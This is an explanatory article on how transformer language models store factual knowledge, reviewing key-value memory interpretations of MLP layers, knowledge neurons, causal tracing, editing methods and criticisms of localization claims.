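# Where language models store facts: key-value memories, knowledge neurons and the evidence from editing

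## What would it mean for a language model to store a fact in a particular place?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model continues with "Seattle", although nobody entered a table of landmarks and cities into it. The model acquired the fact in training, when an automatic procedure adjusted its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, to better predict the next word in a large body of real text. Any record of the fact must therefore be in those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how language models compute their answers, have long asked whether it is in an identifiable part of them. Finding such a part would seem to show which weights to change in order to correct an outdated fact or delete a dangerous one. But "stored in a place" can mean several things, and distinguishing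 them requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that first split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran the Space Needle prompt through GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. GPT-J splits the prompt into nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of.

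Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table and combines with information about the token's position. From then on every position has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream; it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The streams then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to the stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, express this step as a sum:

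$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the last two terms are what that layer's attention and MLP parts add. The plus signs matter a good deal for what follows. Contributions from many layers pile up in one vector, and a later contribution can reinforce an earlier one or cancel it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head, one of several that work side by side in a layer, computes a score for how well each earlier position matches the current one, and turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then forms a weighted sum of vectors $v_j$ derived from those positions:

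$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The condition $j \le i$ means that information flows only from left to right, so "le" is the first position where the model can have the complete name. The stream at "le" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city, its architect or its height, because those words come later. Anything the model retrieves about the Space Needle at "le" therefore can't depend on which of these facts is needed.

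The MLP layer is the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. It works on each position separately, using the same weights at all of them. One matrix multiplies the incoming vector, a simple non-linear function acts on every entry of the result, and a second matrix turns that result back into something the size of the stream. Each entry in the middle is a neuron, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe a neuron as a pair of vectors: one responds to a pattern in the stream, and the other is what the neuron adds to the stream when that pattern occurs. Researchers who treat the MLP layer as a key-value memory call the first vector the neuron's key and the second its value. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too. They are unrelated.)

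After the last layer, the model takes the stream at the final token, "of", computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When Hase and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens, that probability fell to 0.001, so the answer depends almost wholly on the name. The name ends five positions before "of", and only attention can move information between positions. The architecture doesn't determine what information attention moves. The MLP layers at "le" may already have added something that stands for Seattle, which attention then copies to "of". Or attention may copy little more than the identity of the tower, and later layers at "of" supply the city. A mixture is also possible.

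### Facts, weights and activations

Most experiments write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). This format makes controlled comparisons easy, because an experimenter can reword the relation, say from "is located in" to "is situated in", or replace the subject with a similar one, say Paris with Marseille, and see what changes. But triples cover only a small part of what people call knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds may show different trends.

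A model's weights are fixed after training and are the same for every prompt, while its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular prompt. A neuron's two vectors are weights, while the strength of its response at "le" in this sentence is an activation. Facts are stored in the weights and recalled in the activations. Token positions apply only to recall, because a layer's MLP uses the same matrices at "le" as it does at "of". The claim that a model recalls a fact "at the last token of the subject" therefore describes when in the computation the recall happens, and does not narrow down the weights involved any further than the layer concerned.

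Interventions differ in the same way. If an experimenter overwrites an activation partway through a run, the change affects only that run, whereas a changed weight affects every later run that uses it.

A "place" can also be defined in more than one way. Layers, attention heads and neurons are convenient units because they are already part of the architecture, but they do not always correspond to single computations, as Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) stress in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method breaks the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simpler pieces, some of which span several attention heads. If a fact were stored in one of those pieces, a search that examined one neuron or one head at a time could miss it.

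### Three questions that run together

Someone who asks where a model stores a fact may be asking which activations carry the information during recall, which weights produce it, or which weights one could change to alter the answer. These three questions can have different answers.

When a supermarket cashier scans a carton of milk, the till sends the code down a cable to a computer in the back office, which looks up the price in its records and sends back €1.20 for the display. A technician who taps the cable will find the price there. If she records the signal and replays it while the cashier scans a loaf of bread, the display will show €1.20. But the price is stored in the back office, not in the cable. To make the display show €1.50 for milk, she could change the records or program the till to show €1.50 whenever the code for milk comes up. Customers would see the same price either way,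 but if she changed only the till, the old price would stay in the records and appear in the next stock report.

Causal tracing, a technique that restores saved activations in a run where the subject has been corrupted, bears on what information the residual stream carries between a transformer's layers. ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer, bears on what editing the weights can change. Neither technique directly shows which weights produce the information in an unedited model, which is what most people mean by "stored".

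Hase and colleagues explicitly distinguish where a model carries factual information from where best to intervene to change it. They suggest that the two might differ in a transformer because information accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit to one layer may be able to override what other layers have contributed.

### What a strong claim of localization requires

Localization means identifying the components responsible for a behaviour, here the recall of a fact. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls a behaviour localized when only a few components determine it, and adds that almost all parts of a model normally contribute a bit. Localization is therefore a matter of degree and easy to overstate. A strong claim that a particular part stores a particular fact should pass four tests.

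One possible meaning is that the model needs a particular component to recall the fact. The usual test is ablation, which involves switching off or altering the component and seeing what the model can no longer do. The experimenter may set the component's activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends the last option. It tends to keep the network closer to its normal operating range, and well-matched prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", differ in little besides the landmark.

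Ablation can understate or overstate a part's importance. It can understate it because some attention heads take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If a model held two complete copies of a fact, neither would appear necessary. Ablation can overstate importance because removing a part changes how all the others behave. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in an interview for Web of Stories, gave the example of a radio that starts to howl when someone takes out a component, which doesn't mean that the component's function was to suppress howling.

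**The part is sufficient.** To test this, an experimenter corrupts the prompt and restores only the chosen part's original activity. For example, in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) replace the subject with a meaningless placeholder, insert the activations that the chosen neurons and attention heads had on the intact prompt, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.

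A component can pass this test without passing the first one, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Breaking either one removes the answer. Restoring only the head does not bring it back, because the neuron also needs an intact "Peace". Restoring the neuron does, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. A component can therefore be sufficient just because it comes after the ones that retrieved the fact. Elhelo and colleagues add that a sufficient set of components need not encode the whole fact, since other weights may contribute in ways the test does not detect.

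**The part is specific to the fact.** Cutting the power to the till makes the price of milk disappear, but every other price disappears too. Other cases are less obvious. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled the transistors of a simulated game processor one at a time and checked which of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors performed simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", but three games were too few to show this.

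If part of a language model stores a particular fact, disabling that part should leave other facts intact and remove this one however one asks for it. Elhelo and colleagues found sets of components that meet the first condition but not the second. In OLMo-2-7B, with facts about the official languages of countries, switching off the set located for one question format lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same facts in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. These components help the model answer a certain kind of question about a fact, but that isn't enough to count as storing it.

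**The part does better than controls.** An experimenter who intervenes on a located part and gets the predicted effect still has to check whether intervening elsewhere would have the same effect. Suitable controls are parts of the same size chosen at random, or parts located for some other fact. Yona and colleagues use the second kind, comparing the effect of activating the neuron they matched to one person or place with the effect of activating a neuron matched to another. Such controls matter because an intervention can work just as well on parts chosen at random. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness rather than facts, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the best edits to randomly chosen attention heads were often as effective as the best edits to the located ones.

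### The localist and the distributed positions

On the localist view, a model stores each fact in a small, identifiable part of its MLP layers. Meng and colleagues place facts in the middle layers, which on their account recall a subject's properties while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. But they conjecture that any layer in that range could hold a given fact equally well. For many popular people and places, Yona and colleagues trace the model's access to what it has learned about each one to a single neuron.

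On the distributed view, the answer is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP layers at many depths, some of which duplicate one another. The weights involved may also vary with how the question is asked, as Elhelo and colleagues argue. No single part would then hold the fact, even if switching off or rewriting a particular part changes the answer.

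## In what sense is an MLP layer a key-value memory?

The localist position owes much of its appeal to a way of writing down what an MLP layer computes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, leave out a few constant terms and write it as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V$$

where $x$ is the vector that the layer takes from the residual stream, $K$ and $V$ are the two weight matrices, and $f$ is the non-linear function. In the model they studied, $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each matrix has one row per neuron. Row $i$ of $K$ is neuron $i$'s key $k_i$ and row $i$ of $V$ is its value $v_i$, so the formula is a sum over neurons:

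$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key. Applying $f$ to it gives the neuron's coefficient, which determines how much of the neuron's value the layer adds to the stream.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with keys (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,1) and values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. The input (2,1) has dot products 2, 1 and −1 with the keys. ReLU turns these into the coefficients 2, 1 and 0, so the output is $2v_1 + v_2$. The layer returns a mixture of two values, whereas a dictionary would return only the entry that matches the query.

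### The resemblance to a neural memory

The comparison with memory comes from an earlier kind of network. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built one that answers questions about very short stories. In one story Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and the question is where the apple is. The network turns each sentence into two vectors, one for matching and one for output. It compares the question with all the matching vectors and returns a weighted sum of the output vectors. In the notation above, this is

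$$\text{MN}(x) = \text{softmax}(xK^\top)V$$

The only difference from the MLP layer is that softmax, which produces positive weights that add up to one, replaces $f$. In the small example, softmax would give the three entries weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Because the total is fixed, one entry can gain weight only if others lose it. An MLP layer has no fixed total, so any number of its neurons can have large coefficients at once.

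The inventors of the transformer described the parallel in an appendix to one version of their original paper, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) applied it in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removing the MLP layers and giving the attention heads trained key and value vectors that are the same for every text. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their network of 114 million weights did as well as a comparable transformer of 209 million. This merged design also worked better than keeping the MLP layers and replacing their ReLU with softmax.

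The algebra shows only that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where each weight depends on how well the input matches one key. This is true of every such layer, even one with random weights, so it can't show that the entries hold facts or anything else a person would recognize. In the 2015 network, the entries clearly held the sentences of the story, because the program had just written them there. But training sets the keys and values of an MLP layer, and nobody labels them.

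Irie and colleagues show how easily a layer fits the description. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds a small correction to a weight matrix for each training example. The correction is a product of the input $x_t$ that the matrix received and an error signal $e_t$. After training, the matrix's output for a new input is

$$xW = xW_0 + \sum_t (x \cdot x_t)\, e_t$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. This too is a key-value memory, but it has one entry for every training example instead of one for every neuron. Nor is it the only alternative. The linear associative memory, on which the editing method ROME relies, is another way to treat a single matrix as a store. These descriptions are all correct, and they disagree about what the entries are.

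Neurons are still worth looking at because $f$ acts on each one separately, while it doesn't act directly on the entries of the layer's output vector. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this difference matters in practice. They looked for the smallest set of components that explains how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets of output entries that explained the behavior equally well.

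Most current models use a slightly different MLP layer, with a third matrix called a gate. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) gives the formula for models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The output is still a weighted sum of values, but each coefficient is now a product:

$$c_i = f(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron now has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its coefficient can be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) recover something like a single key for each sign of the coefficient. When the coefficient is large and positive, the neuron mainly detects the direction $u_i + g_i$, and when it is large and negative, the direction $u_i - g_i$. They therefore count each neuron as two entries with opposite values. The key-value reading still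 applies to newer models, but a neuron no longer has exactly one key.

### What the keys match

Geva and colleagues then asked what a trained model's entries contain. They used a 16-layer transformer with 247 million weights, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 keys.

They picked 160 keys at random, ten from each layer. For each key, they computed the neuron's coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared wording, such as the same last word, and semantic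 if they shared a topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one of them. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 1 matched prefixes ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 matched military sentences ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 matched sentences about television shows that had no particular words in common. In a further experiment on 1,600 keys, deleting the last token of a prefix changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but the last token mattered less in the upper layers, which is consistent with the patterns there being less shallow.

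These results cover only the prefixes that activate each key most strongly. In the same model, a typical prefix gives 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons a coefficient above zero, so the average neuron is active on 10% to 50% of prefixes, or at least ten million in a text of this size. The students saw 25 of these for each key. Only one student annotated each key, and some keys look more coherent than they are. For example, most of the top prefixes for one key in layer 5 end in "press", but they include players pressing buttons, press conferences and a wrestling move.

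Later work confirms that the choice of examples matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can tell a neuron's examples from those of other neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. This worked well when the examples came from the neuron's strongest activations, and noticeably worse when they came from its whole range. *MemoryLLM* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that the number of possible prefixes is unlimited, so nobody can list everything a key might match. To avoid this, it proposes a new kind of model whose MLP layers receive vectors that depend only on the current token.

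A key could hold at most part of a fact. It might match mentions of the Space Needle, or a question about where something is, but "Seattle" would have to come from the value.

### Reading the values as words

To see what a value contributes, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it were the final state of the stream. They multiplied it by $E$, the matrix that the model uses to score the words of its vocabulary, and turned the scores into probabilities:

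$$p_i = \text{softmax}(v_i E)$$

This assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing in layer 3 as at the end of the model, an assumption the paper calls naive.

If a neuron stored a rule of the form "after this pattern comes this word", the top word of its value should be the word that follows the prefix its key matches best. Up to layer 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 on, the share of neurons for which it did rose, reaching 3.5% in the best layer. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time, so the values clearly carry some information about what comes next. But random guessing is a weak baseline, since always guessing "the" would be right about 5% of the time in ordinary English.

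Among the 100 values that gave their top word the highest probability, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word followed at least one of the key's 50 best prefixes. One value's top word was "part", which followed 92% of its key's best prefixes, including one that ended in "in large". Another's was "line", which followed 84%, including one that ended in "ship of the". These neurons have learned set phrases, a kind of knowledge very different from a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

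Looking only at the top word may be too strict. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at the top 30 instead. Their starting point is that adding $c_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies the probability of a word $w$, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, by

$$\exp(c_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

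where $e_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score $w$. The term $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so every value has a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The coefficient $c_i$ changes with the input and determines how strongly the layer applies that ranking.

Annotators examined ten values from each layer of the 16-layer Wikipedia model and of GPT-2. They connected 55.1% of the values' top words to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. One of GPT-2's values ranks "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" highly. Such values appeared in all layers, not just the upper ones. When shown random vectors as a control, the annotators still connected 22.7% and 16% of the top words to a concept. People evidently see patterns in noise fairly often, and the key annotations had no such control.

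Geva and colleagues also chose ten values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and set their coefficients to 3 for every input. On prompts that tend to provoke abusive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. So the rankings do affect what the model writes. But these values promote a kind of word, and the same value could help with many different sentences.

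### Most predictions are mixtures

People who cite the key-value picture in support of localized facts often leave out the second half of the 2020 paper, which examines how the entries combine. Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 prefixes that it had not seen in training. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer were active, so each layer was adding up roughly 400 to 2,000 values at a time. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the prefixes, the top word of the layer's whole output differed from the top word of every single value in that layer.

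As a made-up example, suppose one value promotes cities in the Pacific Northwest and gives Portland a score of 3, Seattle 2 and Toronto 0. Another promotes cities with a famous tower and gives Portland 0, Seattle 2 and Toronto 3. If both have a coefficient of 1, the totals are 3, 4 and 3. The layer's top word is "Seattle", although neither value ranks it first and no single entry stores the Space Needle's location.

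If each fact had its own neuron, recall would look like a lookup. One neuron's coefficient would be much larger than the rest, and the layer's top word would be the top word of that neuron's value. Geva and colleagues found that a single neuron dominated in only a minority of cases. Where at least one value agreed with the layer's output, the prediction was often one that needs little factual knowledge: the word to be predicted was a very common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%.

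This is evidence against one neuron per fact, but it is inconclusive. The 4,000 prefixes came from ordinary Wikipedia text, not questions about facts, so recall of facts might be an exception. In the lower layers, the comparison also depends on the naive reading of values as words. And a neuron might stand for the Space Needle without having any city as its top word, if later layers supply "Seattle". Yona and colleagues trace a model's access to well-known people and places to neurons that would be of this kind. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that an MLP layer usually finds an answer by picking out the one entry that contains it.

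In their follow-up on values, Geva and colleagues also found that single values were easier to interpret than the output of the whole layer. In the Wikipedia model, they could connect 55.1% of the top words of single values to a concept, but only 19.7% of the top words of whole-layer outputs. In GPT-2, the figures were 36.7% and 11.8%. These percentages exclude punctuation and very common words.

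Mixing continues from one layer to the next, because each layer only adds to the stream. In the 2020 study, the stream's leading word usually stayed the same after an MLP layer added its output, even though the layer's own top word was generally different. When the leading word did change, it usually became a third word, a sort of compromise, rather than the MLP layer's top word. In a sample of 100 such changes in the last layer, 34 were to a related word, for example from "gastric" to "stomach", and the other 66 were to something quite different.

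The models discussed so far are small and old by today's standards, but newer ones also use many neurons to produce an answer. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer, Austin, back through the network. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the score they were tracing. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. In the latter group, a single neuron in layer 23 had a surprisingly large effect. By changing its activation, they could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. Because this neuron affects answers about many states, it can't be where the model stores the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

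### Neurons compared with learned features

By the time these newer results appeared, many researchers had stopped using neurons as units of analysis, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular replacement is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, while using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing. The sparse autoencoder's formula has the same form as the MLP layer's, with one vector to detect each feature and another to write it back. A related network, the transcoder, is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also using only a few features at a time.

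If neurons were merely a bad choice of entries, features should be much easier to interpret than neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEBench, a set of automatic tests designed for sparse autoencoders. The table gives some of their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The second column uses only the ten neurons with the largest coefficients on each token, and the last column is for a network with random weights.

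| Test | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Autoencoder features | Transcoder features | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when the unit is active | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| How well a few units reveal a property of the text | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| How often a simple concept splits across units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
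| How well the units separate entangled concepts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Share of variation in the layer's output that the units reproduce | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

Features do better than neurons on most of these tests, but usually not by much, and the scores vary more between settings than between methods. Ye and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new method for finding features should first compare it with plain neurons, which seems right. It is less clear whether neurons are therefore interpretable, because random weights score almost as well on the first two tests. The bottom row shows that the layer's output mixes the contributions of many neurons, since the ten strongest of its 9,216 neurons reproduce only 16% of the variation in that output. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the figure is 24%.

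One of the paper's authors also read the ten strongest examples for 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Eight of the neurons and nine of the features seemed to stand for a concept. Another six of each tracked something superficial, such as a particular word, and 36 neurons and 35 features showed no clear pattern. The 2020 study, by contrast, found a pattern in every key, but the two studies used different models and standards. A key with three or four patterns, each covering some of its examples, could easily fail the newer test even though it passes the older one.

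The neurons and the features are also largely different sets. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of the neurons with those of a transcoder for the same layer. They found no close counterpart for 41% of the neurons or for 66% of the transcoder's features, and only 527 pairs were nearly identical. The transcoder may have separated real components that the neurons mix, or it may have produced features that the model doesn't use.

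Shabalin and Piotrowski offer evidence for the second possibility. In 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion weights, they looked for features whose input and output vectors both match those of a single neuron, using a looser criterion than the 2025 study. Such features were a minority, but they were active far more often than the rest, and in late layers they typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. When they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times matched a neuron, while the features that didn't match one depended more on the starting point.

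Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a neuron and a transcoder feature devoted to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the transcoder feature they selected was active on the phrase itself in its strongest example. For neurons, the figure was close to zero in ordinary models and 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLP layers into separate "experts". Yet the activity of the neurons selected for a phrase showed almost perfectly whether a text contained it, even when no neuron was specific to the phrase. A fact about one landmark is at least as specific as a two-word phrase, so most facts probably don't have a neuron of their own either.

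## Can a fact, or a person, be traced to a handful of neurons?

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to find neurons for individual facts. Geva and colleagues had picked neurons and looked at what activated them. Dai's team instead picked a fact and searched for the neurons that help the model give the right answer, which they called knowledge neurons. They published a much revised version of the paper in 2022, but the most thorough criticism concerns the 2021 version.

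The model was BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, 36,864 in all. A typical prompt is "The capital of Azerbaijan is", followed by a blank where "Baku" belongs. The method uses only the activations at the position of the blank, so attention must already have brought some information about Azerbaijan there.

### From a fact to its neurons

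The search starts by giving every neuron a score for a single prompt. Let $\bar{w}$ be the neuron's activation on that prompt, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter holds the neuron at $w$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The derivative inside the integral is a gradient, which measures how much the probability changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The technique is called integrated gradients because it adds up these gradients as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. In practice, a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral.

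A made-up case shows why the gradient at a single activation is not enough. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 lifts the probability of "Baku" from 0.5 to 0.9, and that raising it further changes nothing. If the actual activation is 2, the gradient there is zero and the neuron looks useless. But the integrated score is 0.4, which is exactly how much the probability would fall if the neuron were switched off. The score always matches the result of ablating that one neuron, because the integral in the formula as written equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$.

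For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score. Because this threshold is relative, at least one neuron always passes, even if it contributes very little.

Some of these neurons may respond to the wording of the prompt. To remove them, the method compares several prompts for the same fact, taken from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote an average of about nine templates per relation. The templates for the language of a book include "[X] was written in [Y]" and "The language of [X] is [Y]". A neuron related to the fact should pass the threshold for most wordings, so the method keeps only the neurons that pass it in a given share of the prompts. Dai and colleagues start that share at 70%, then raise or lower it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

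Because of this last step, the small number is partly a choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the procedure and found that, before any tuning, the average number of neurons that passed ranged from well under one per fact for one relation to more than ten for another. Tuning brings both averages into the same narrow range, so the final count is weak evidence of how concentrated a fact is. The small number isn't purely an artifact of tuning, though, because the 2021 version used fixed thresholds (0.3 times the highest score and half of the prompts) and still found only 5.99 neurons per fact.

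### What the neurons do in BERT

With the tuned procedure, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 or rise to about 0.79. As a control, they chose neurons by activation strength instead of by the score. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, so high activation alone doesn't show that a neuron matters to the fact.

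The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters selected the neurons using a score that already measures how turning a neuron off affects the answer. This selection does not guarantee that other facts remain intact, but in the 2021 version they mostly did. Suppressing one fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question by 0.39%.

The first version also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. For each fact, the team collected ten sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and ten that mentioned only the subject. The neurons' average activation was 0.451 when both appeared and 0.020 when only the subject did. The neurons for Azerbaijan's capital responded strongly (9.40) to a sentence calling Baku the country's capital and largest city, but hardly at all (0.64) to what looks like a property listing, "Villa, Baku,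 Azerbaijan", so they don't simply respond to the two names together.

If a neuron's value holds the answer, rewriting the value should change the answer. Dai and colleagues took the values of a fact's neurons, subtracted the word vector for the old answer and added the one for a new answer. In the 2022 version of their paper, BERT then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases. The same operation on randomly chosen neurons never succeeded.

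### Erasing a whole relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to remove every fact of one kind, such as everyone's place of birth. They collected the neurons that recurred across many facts with the same relation and overwrote those neurons' values. The table gives their 2021 results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a rise indicates damage to the model.

| Erased relation | Neurons changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity on other relations |
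|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 123.1 → 131.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 142.0 → 144.7 |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 121.9 → 126.5 |
| Work location | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 135.7 → 154.2 |

In two of the four rows, BERT could rarely name a birthplace or an occupation even before the erasure, so there was almost nothing to erase. In the other two, BERT kept 40% to 60% of its accuracy. The 2022 version set the values to zero and reported perplexity throughout. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relations and by 1% to 10% on others, so the effect was clearly selective.

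But an effect on a whole relation also suggests that the neurons aren't specific to individual facts. In the 2022 version, each fact had about four neurons, and two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. In the 2021 examples, neuron 1,122 of layer 10 is listed for both Azerbaijan's capital and the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, who was born in Vienna, even though the relations differ. Perhaps it helps with any question whose answer is a capital city.

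*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Deactivating certain neurons makes a model worse at recalling facts that share a relation, and the harm grows as more of them are deactivated. Some of these neurons serve several relations, including ones that have little to do with each other. Deactivating the neurons for one relation can even improve the model's answers about another, which would be strange if those neurons simply stored facts.

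### Christiano's objections

Soon after the first version appeared, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in an online discussion that it showed much less than its admirers believed. He accepted that a few neurons out of nearly 40,000 could interfere with the recall of a particular fact, but doubted that this revealed where the fact was stored. The 2022 version answers some of his objections but not others.

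His simplest point was that most of the knowledge survives. Turning off about six neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 37.03% in the 2021 version, and turning off about four lowered it by 29.03% in the published version. A model that has lost its record of Azerbaijan's capital should do no better than guess among plausible cities, and nothing in either version suggests that BERT is reduced to that. A defender could reply that the rest of the fact is in neurons that just missed the threshold, or in further copies, but that would mean the handful isn't where the fact is stored.

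Christiano added that even a complete loss would prove little, since a model's correct operation can be fragile. Later work supports him. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that masking as few as three neurons can make a model with billions of weights collapse, which doesn't mean that those three neurons store the model's command of language. Knowledge neurons have a far more selective effect, so they are not just weak points of this kind, but the argument that they store facts then depends on that selectivity rather than on the size of the damage.

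Christiano also doubted that the neurons do nothing else. Dai and colleagues considered the 0.39% drop on unrelated facts negligible, but he thought it was large for the removal of about 0.02% of the neurons, since training with dropout, which randomly switches off activations, should make a model robust to much bigger losses. The low overlap between relations in the 2022 version partly answers this doubt, but it covers only other facts of the same format and doesn't test what else a neuron might do for a language model. Niu and colleagues later used the same method to find neurons for grammatical number.

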